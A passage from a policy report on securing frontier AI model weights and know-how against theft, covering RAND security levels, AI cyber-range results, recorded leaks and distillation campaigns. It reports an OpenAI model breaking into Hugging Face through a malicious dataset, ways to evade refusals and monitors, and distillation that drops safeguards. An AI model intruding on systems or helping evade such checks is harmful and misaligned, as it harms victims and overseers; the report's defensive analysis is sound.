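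The scores are for an average technology company with ordinary commercial security, so they don't show how a well-guarded AI developer would fare. An attack counts as a success if it gets the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, but much less about states and about physical and human methods, which matter most for an export control aimed at a major power.

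RAND suspects its estimates are too low. State intruders often stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the well-funded state operations they knew of had never become public. This makes the lack of any confirmed weight theft even less reassuring.

### Five levels of protection

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and listed the measures a system would need at each level. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

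| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Commercial security products, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
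| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Limits on output built into the hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

From SL3 upwards, defenders have to assume that an attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. At SL4, they also stop relying on software alone at the most critical points. For instance, a hardware limit on data transfer speed still holds if an intruder controls every computer behind it. Confidential computing similarly keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of a chip, so someone who has taken over the rest of the machine can't read it.

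If a control is aimed at China or Russia, only SL4 and SL5 are designed to stop the relevant attacker. Which of the two is needed depends on how badly the state wants the model. Leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is designed to stop, while SL5 is meant for the handful to which they give the highest priority. A state that believed an American model would decide the AI race would presumably give stealing it that priority.

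Even SL4 allows some attacks to succeed. Suppose it stops nine operations in ten and a state tries five times a year. The state would succeed about once every two years on average, and a one-year lead would give 9.4 months of expected denial. If the defences stopped only half of the attempts, expected denial would fall to 4.4 months. RAND gives no such percentages because its experts disagreed too much. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

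They also argued about particular measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people have authorised access, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. Limits on output rates were just as controversial, with supporters thinking they could prevent theft without much inconvenience and opponents thinking they would fail and badly disrupt normal use.

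On RAND's scale, the January 2025 rule's conditions for weights held abroad fall between SL3 and SL4. Dedicated machines and an insider-threat programme are SL3 measures. The cloud security standard that the rule required appears at SL4, as do limits on output rates, although RAND wants hardware to enforce those limits. RAND's SL4 list goes further than the rule, with measures such as an empowered security team that has experience against intelligence agencies. RAND also warns that a company has a much harder time protecting weights in a country whose intelligence service is willing to act against the company, so a rule that lets weights go abroad has to consider the host government as well as thieves.

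### Building for the most capable states

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants leading developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of the requirements that take years to prepare for in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of anything public.

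Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights sit in separate enclaves that run only code the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence, including shielding against leaked radio signals, and nobody enters the protected areas alone.

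This design doesn't suit a model on public sale, because customers need a connection to it. For the same reason, RAND exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation and called for research into special hardware that could protect them. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer whose AI does much of its research, which makes using the model internally worth more than selling access. Customers were already using the two models in the June 2026 order over the internet. A government that wants to deny a capability to a major state therefore has a better chance if it acts before the developer starts selling access and can insist that the model be kept for internal use.

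Several parts of the design may not work yet. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can resist a top state agency. If the links can't, developers could no longer train one model across several data centres in the usual way. One speculative alternative is to carry updates between sites once a day on physical media. Today's AI chips also fall short, because the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host computer's main processor, and commercial makers generally don't design against physical attacks.

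The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and doesn't expect all of them to work under these conditions all the time. This would save a great deal of inconvenience, but a developer that waits for an alarming test result would leave the model less protected for up to half a year. At an average of 2 leaks a year, the model would have a 63% chance of leaking in that time, and at 0.1 leaks a year about 5%. The plan therefore works only if developers already have reasonably good security or decide to switch well before the dangerous model exists.

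### Know-how that fits in a conversation

A valuable algorithmic insight may take only a few sentences to explain, so it can leak in ways that a huge file of weights can't. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to these insights, with 44 attack vectors and a separate set of five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

Stolen insights could undo much of what chip controls achieve. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that was two years behind and stole every improvement could do with one chip what previously took eight. The real gain would be smaller, because a rival can read published research and makes its own discoveries.

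Participants in the study rated human intelligence and other non-technical threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. Information can also leak without a spy, when researchers reveal it in conference talks and casual conversations. Encrypting servers doesn't prevent this.

The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method and few devices hold it. At ISL1 and ISL2, this takes little more than good general security. A normal company can probably also manage ISL3, which adds formal rules about who may see what, separate networks and an insider-threat programme. At ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might work in isolated, shielded facilities, undergo government-style vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with work more than the equivalent protection for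 weights, because they affect people's everyday conversations.

A developer may reasonably aim for stronger protection of its weights than of its insights, such as level 4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights. An export control on the model would then still work against many thieves, but a state could steal the insights and learn how to build a similar model. How much that helps the state depends on its chips. Chip controls therefore limit the harm from stolen insights more than the harm from stolen weights, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

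### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

The public commitments mentioned earlier, to guard weights against crime syndicates and insiders, correspond to SL3. SL3 might be enough for a control aimed at terrorists, since RAND puts well-funded terrorist groups in the same class of attacker. A control aimed at a major state would need security one or two levels higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

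Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though being named in it doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement suggests that at least some people at these companies take state attackers seriously. The draft's target date of 2028 or 2029 suggests that the industry is still years away from stopping such attackers.

A developer's commitment is also only a statement of whom it intends to stop. To know whether it has succeeded, an outsider would need access to its systems and an agreed way to test them. For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked what the field most needs. Ways to audit the security of AI companies came seventh in importance, and standards for attack tests by top-tier specialists came second in cost-effectiveness. Their high rank on a list of things to develop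 suggests that such audits are not yet routine.

Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. In 2024, RAND's experts had overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step, and RAND had recommended developing a similar module. Two years later, the field still saw both as major gaps. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Companies can't provide that themselves, and according to the agenda, no single company can handle state attackers.

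Three of the ranking's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI developers and so stands to gain from the ranking. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict of interest is a reason for caution about how high audits rank, but a government that relies on a developer's security would still need some way to check it.

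### AI models as attackers

RAND's experts made their estimates in early 2024, when finding a new flaw in well-maintained software took rare skills. By late 2026, AI models could do much of that work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

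AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no weak path for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

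| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed in all twelve less than 5% of the time.

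The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A human security team might have noticed an intruder at work for 15 hours. But a state that had stolen the weights could also run the model without safeguards and make many attempts.

Breaking into Zero Energy is also different from stealing weights from a well-guarded data centre. An SL5 enclave has no outside connection to attack, runs only approved code and releases data too slowly for a quick theft. AISI's test doesn't cover these obstacles or the possibility of bribing an engineer. Zero Energy is more like the office network where a company's researchers might keep documents and code, so the result is more worrying for algorithmic insights, and for any developer that keeps its weights on a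 network with only ordinary business security.

Tests on real products show the models' limits more clearly. One set of challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest group, which Irregular calls Elite. That is somewhat reassuring for defenders, but the success rate on hard challenges more than doubled from one model to the next.

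OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a single high-level instruction. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers its own results consistent with the rating for both Astra models.

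RAND defined its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a developer can drop a level without changing anything if attackers get better tools. A crime syndicate with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could find software flaws that only states could find in 2024. It would still lack a state's ability to plant an agent or tamper with equipment on its way to the data centre. SL3 therefore probably needs stronger protection against hacking than RAND listed, but its rules on staff and buildings are much less out of date.

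AI attackers are also improving faster than developers can put up secure buildings. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length would grow about 34-fold in two years, so a security plan for 2028 has to anticipate attackers that nobody can test against yet.

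Most outsiders can reach these models only with the safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten different attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also watches for risky users and applies stricter limits to them, which makes repeated attempts harder. A thief with the weights faces no such limits and could use the stolen model to attack the developer again. One leak can therefore make the next more likely, which the earlier calculation leaves out because it assumes a constant leak rate.

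### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and AI has already made this much faster. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). AISI and the NCSC also suggest using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate intruders, and automate responses to attacks.

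So far, the benefits haven't prevented more attacks. In September 2026, software companies were issuing fixes at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon nevertheless expected AI to favour attackers, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attackers succeeded mostly against organisations that had neglected basic security, and that none had used a new kind of weakness.

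A leading AI developer is in a better position than most of those organisations because it can use its newest model to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has access to that model. If its weights sit in a small enclave with little software, the model also has much less code to check than in a normal company. This advantage may last only until a comparable model becomes available elsewhere, but any fixes made before then remain in place. This is a good argument for giving security teams early access to new models. Early access doesn't help much against insiders, who can misuse systems that work as designed.

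### What high security costs

RAND expects security to interfere much more with daily work from SL4 upwards. The developer has to prioritize preventing leaks over other goals, check its investors' backgrounds and sometimes test its employees' integrity. At SL5, an engineer can't just plug a laptop into an isolated machine to diagnose an urgent fault. Researchers lose time waiting for someone to approve their code or escort them into a protected room.

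If these delays shrink a developer's lead, they also reduce the benefit of security. Suppose a developer that is one year ahead cuts its leak rate from 2 a year to 0.1. The new measures increase denial overall as long as they leave it with a lead of more than about 5.3 months, so it could lose more than half of its lead and still benefit. If it is only four months ahead, it can lose only about one month before the measures reduce denial. Security that slowed research by 10% would shrink the lead by that much in less than a year.

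Many staff would have to accept closer scrutiny, and some would lose their access. The SL5 draft proposes five levels of vetting, ranging from a basic review to interviews with the employee and references. Developers that rely on foreign researchers have the most to lose, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also worry that collaboration would suffer, because researchers who know only their own part of a project can't easily help with the rest.

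High security can also make a developer harder to scrutinise. Under the SL5 draft, research into a model's internal workings takes place inside the enclaves, where only approved code runs. An outside researcher would need the highest level of vetting or an escort, so outside checks on safety could weaken just as the models become more dangerous. Inside the company, few employees may know enough about the whole of a project to recognise that something is wrong with it.

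Much of this burden depends on how the developer sets up its security. RAND notes that better software for working with weights lets many people use them without being able to copy them, which eases the conflict over how many people should have access. Testers don't need a copy to study a model's behaviour, and AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. A developer can also reserve the strictest measures for its few most dangerous models and do other research under ordinary security. The cheaper measures up to SL3 are worth having because they protect trade secrets as well as national security.

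SL4 is hardest for a company to justify when it adopts the measures alone. It would fall behind American competitors that stayed at SL3, and most of the benefit to national security would go to other people. *AI Security Priorities* therefore recommends public money for measures that companies can't justify commercially. A domestic security requirement would go further by imposing the same delays on every American developer. It would close the domestic gap in the January 2025 rule, but it would also slow them all relative to foreign developers.

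## Recorded thefts, insider cases and unauthorised access

Some leaks have already happened, and the public cases add to expert estimates of how a model might leak. They are a biased sample, because a theft becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody then discloses it. They still show which defences failed, what outsiders got, and how long each case took to become public.

### Two restricted releases that leaked within days

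On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and written working attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the aim as giving defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

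Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The evidence came from an unnamed source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration by the group. One member reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that some of this knowledge came from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, the group had been building simple websites with the model, and one member claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

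Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* quotes the company as saying it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its core systems. A week later, a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), said Anthropic had reported revoking the access, which amounts to confirming that outsiders got in. The guessed address, the contractor's employee and the two weeks of use still rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

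There is no public evidence that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the leak by cutting off the group's access. But there is also no public sign that Anthropic had noticed the group before reporters did, and spies would not have given a journalist a demonstration the way this group did.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". If, for example, 2,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 86%. Lindner also said China must already have breached the model, but he was guessing from how easily the group had got in.

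In April, the only restriction on Mythos Preview was Anthropic's own, and the government's order came in June. Like an export control, Anthropic's restriction mostly limited those who complied with it. A few curious forum members reportedly had access to the model when CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure, did not. Still, Project Glasswing achieved part of its purpose in those two weeks. Mozilla announced on 21 April that it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, and the forum members reportedly attacked nobody.

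Meta's first Llama model leaked almost as quickly in 2023. In February, Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. People shared them over BitTorrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file also pass it on. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not take back the files that many people had already downloaded. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

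No software export control covered Llama. The January 2025 rule would not have covered it either, because training the largest version took only about half a percent of the computing power at which that rule applied. Meta's licence was a contract, and enforcing it could not recover a leaked file. Meta had given each approved researcher a complete copy, whereas Anthropic gave its partners access that it could withdraw.

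Both of these models leaked in their first week. The chance of that would be less than 4% for a model at 2 leaks a year, the higher rate in the earlier calculation. The two may not be typical, because a restricted release attracts this kind of attention mainly when it leaks. But a government should probably expect a much higher leak rate from a model that dozens of organisations share than from one that stays inside its developer.

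### Know-how taken from Google and OpenAI

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee involved data-centre technology rather than model weights. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. Starting in May 2022, he copied confidential files to a personal account for about a year. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than two thousand pages. The files described Google's custom chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

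According to the indictment in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested*, Ding pasted material into a note-taking program and saved the notes as PDF files before uploading them. This allegedly evaded the system Google used to detect confidential data leaving the company. A colleague also allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance in December 2023, which made it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

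Limits on data transfer can slow the theft of weights but do little against this kind of copying. Two thousand pages at 100 kilobytes each come to 200 megabytes. A connection so slow that it would take six months to copy a two-terabyte model could transfer those pages in under half an hour.

Vetting at hiring would probably not have caught Ding either. A Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer in June 2022, three years after he joined Google and three weeks after his first upload. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which wrote in one document that it just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. The January 2025 rule exempted permanent employees like Ding from its deemed-export requirement, so it would have left Google to stop him.

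Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But more than 21 months passed between the first upload and Ding's arrest in March 2024. In that time, he downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft counts stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal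 After IP Theft Trial*).

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year and almost $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

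It is unclear whether any Chinese company gained from the theft. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Ding with an export violation, although the Commerce Department helped investigate. The case supports the earlier point that an export rule adds little to existing law against insiders. It also suggests that existing law deters insiders less than its maximum penalties imply.

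In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, bases this account on two people who knew about the incident.

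OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and they saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, then wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired Aschenbrenner, who called the dismissal politically motivated. The company denied that his security concerns had led to it.

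The decision to stay silent may have seemed reasonable in 2023, when no software export control on AI models existed. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, thought the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. Less than two years later, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Keeping quiet about a theft today would be much harder to defend.

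### Break-ins at model hosts in 2026

Two companies that store or run models for others suffered break-ins in the second half of 2026. In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets, by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the site's data-processing software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with public models.

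Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was behind them. It learned this only when OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The incident had little direct bearing on export controls, since much of what Hugging Face hosts is already public. But it shows how hard it is to identify an attacker, even with detailed records. A foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to come forward as OpenAI did.

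In October, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. They first stole login secrets that customers had stored with the company. Later that month, they broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used that access to reach more customer data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing records, datasets and other AI-related data among the data they obtained. Fireworks reported the break-in to law enforcement and gave its customers a fuller account in November, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

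The stolen material also included some model weights. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) summarises the company's notice, which lists unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. These were probably customised versions of open-weight models, which are a large part of Fireworks' business, and nothing suggests they came from a leading developer. Still, criminals stole private weights for money, with no known help from a state.

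### What an empty record is worth

No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, and none of the 2026 cases above involves a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model. Such thefts may have happened without yet coming to light, because the known cases were exposed in ways that a spy would try to prevent.

| Case | How the public found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|
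| First Llama model | Someone posted the files openly | None |
| Mythos Preview | A source and the group itself talked to reporters | Two weeks |
| Hugging Face | The company disclosed it | Days after detection |
| Fireworks AI | The company disclosed it | Three days for the first notice, a month for the fuller one |
| OpenAI | Two people talked to a newspaper | At least 14 months |
| Linwei Ding | Google reported it and prosecutors charged him | More than 21 months |

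The two longest delays were in cases of stolen know-how, the kind of material a rival developer would want. If someone stole a model in June 2025 and disclosure took as long as it did in Ding's case, the public would learn of the theft in the spring of 2027.

Some thefts may never become public, but the earlier calculation of what an empty record shows assumed that they all do. Suppose instead that only one in five does. This figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. If thefts happen once every two years on average, the chance of seeing none in three years rises from 22% to 74%. At one theft a year, it rises from 5% to 55%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that thefts happen every two years and that they never happen should still give the first possibility a 43% chance after three years without a publicly known theft.

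Victims have reasons to keep thefts quiet. A developer that admits losing its weights may frighten customers and investors, and it invites stricter government rules. California now has a channel for developers to report AI safety incidents to state officials, but these reports need not become public. Governments may also stay silent, because an announcement can show the thief how the theft was detected, and bringing charges could force them to reveal intelligence sources in court.

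A link to a state is hard to prove, even when a case reaches court. Prosecutors in the Ding case had evidence that he planned to work with entities controlled by the Chinese government and had applied to a government talent programme, but the judge found it insufficient. A list of proven state thefts would therefore omit some thefts that helped a state.

States also have the means and the motive to steal AI models. The Cipher Brief points to Chinese operations that breached Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. It says unreleased models will probably be especially attractive targets because they are more advanced than anything on sale. Outsiders would also find such a theft hard to recognise, since they would have no public version to compare with the stolen one.

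Some evidence, however, suggests that Chinese companies do not have the weights of the best American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of American models. A company that already had the weights would have much less reason to collect a model's answers. Kimi K3's poor results on browser attacks also suggest that Moonshot had no copy of the best American models to learn from. But this evidence is only about companies, and an intelligence service that stole a model for its own hacking might not share it with them.

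### The routes thieves used and the routes experts fear

The known cases fit only some of the nine categories in RAND's survey. Intruders used stolen credentials at Fireworks and ran unauthorised code at Hugging Face. The Mythos group bypassed an access control, apparently with an insider's help, and Ding used access that Google had given him. Neither eavesdropping nor a physical break-in to reach a model appears in any public account of these cases.

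The cases best support the experts' view that know-how leaks easily through people and conversations. Ding needed no special hacking skills, and the OpenAI hacker found valuable details in staff discussions without reaching the systems that held the models.

Some of these breaches came through outside companies, so guarding a developer's own buildings would not have been enough to prevent them. The Mythos group got in through a contractor's environment, using information that hackers had obtained from Mercor, and the second Fireworks breach began at a cloud provider. RAND lists compromised suppliers among its categories, but the January 2025 rule's conditions for data centres would not have covered a contractor who could only send requests to a hosted model.

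Fairly ordinary measures might have prevented several of these leaks. Anthropic's contractor could have required each user to prove who they were, so that knowing the model's address was not enough to use it. Google could have limited which files Ding could open or looked into his uploads sooner. These measures belong at SL2 or SL3.

The public record does not show that the more expensive measures at SL4 and SL5 are unnecessary. Crude methods leave traces, and people who post stolen files or talk to reporters make themselves known, but a state that used a hidden software flaw or tampered with equipment before delivery would try to leave no trace. A developer that planned only from the public record would defend itself against careless partners, criminals and dishonest employees, but might remain vulnerable to the foreign intelligence services that export controls are often meant to keep out.

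## Distillation and resold access: leaks that leave the weights in place

A rival can also learn from a model by paying for its answers, without breaking in. It needs an account, which someone else may have opened, and a model of its own to train on the answers. The original model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so even perfect protection of them would not prevent this kind of leak.

### How distillation works

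Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. A company that wants its student to get better at programming, for example, collects many programming problems. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and discards those that turn out to be wrong. Then it trains the student to predict the saved answers piece by piece, as a model learns from ordinary text. After enough examples, the student tends to give similar answers to problems it has not seen before.

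Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. In that version, the student model also learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to each possible answer, which carry more information than the answer alone. Customers of a hosted model usually see only text, but the text is still valuable because good training data is expensive and a strong model can write it in bulk. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash.

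The teacher model can also generate practice tasks, or grade the student model's attempts while the student learns by trial and error. A grade may be only a few characters long, but it can replace a human expert's judgement.

Toner, who heads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told the senators that distillation can't steal a model wholesale. It lets a company shorten or skip some phases of training, but the company still needs a capable starting model and the chips to train it. The student also learns only what the company asks about. If safeguards make the teacher refuse to write attack code, the student gets no attack code to learn from, although ordinary programming skill is useful to hackers too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that the student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

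### How much a set of answers conveys

Some well-known distillation sets are tiny. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two that researchers use to teach models to work through problems in long written steps. S1 contains 1,000 mathematics and science examples with reasoning from Gemini, and LIMO contains 817 examples. An S1 example averages about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so the whole set is roughly 20 megabytes, far too small for a limit on data transfer to stop.

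Researchers had found that adding more examples to sets like these helped little or even made the student worse. But in *NaturalThoughts* (2025), which used a broader set of questions, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples improved the student on tasks that need both knowledge and reasoning, and the gains had not levelled off at 500,000. The choice of examples also mattered, since a student trained on the NaturalThoughts data beat one with the same starting model and teacher but more data.

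The gains from distillation can be narrow. In a chemistry experiment, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) increased the number of examples from a specialist teacher from 50,000 to 360,000. The student's score on the tasks it had trained for rose from 19.3 to 32.5, but its performance on other chemistry tasks hardly changed, and outside chemistry it got slightly worse. A company that wants a good all-round model therefore has to ask about many subjects, which takes more answers and makes the campaign easier to notice.

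None of these experiments measured what a leading Chinese developer gains from training on millions of answers from a leading American model. Such a developer already has a strong student model and can combine the answers with its own data and further training.

A model's answers also remain useful after access to it ends. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages, which they could use to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models even if OpenAI closed their account.

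### What the developers and the US government reported

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. According to an essay in Just Security that recounts both episodes, Google later reported similar attempts against Gemini.

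The most detailed company report came from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
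| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use and coordination of tools |

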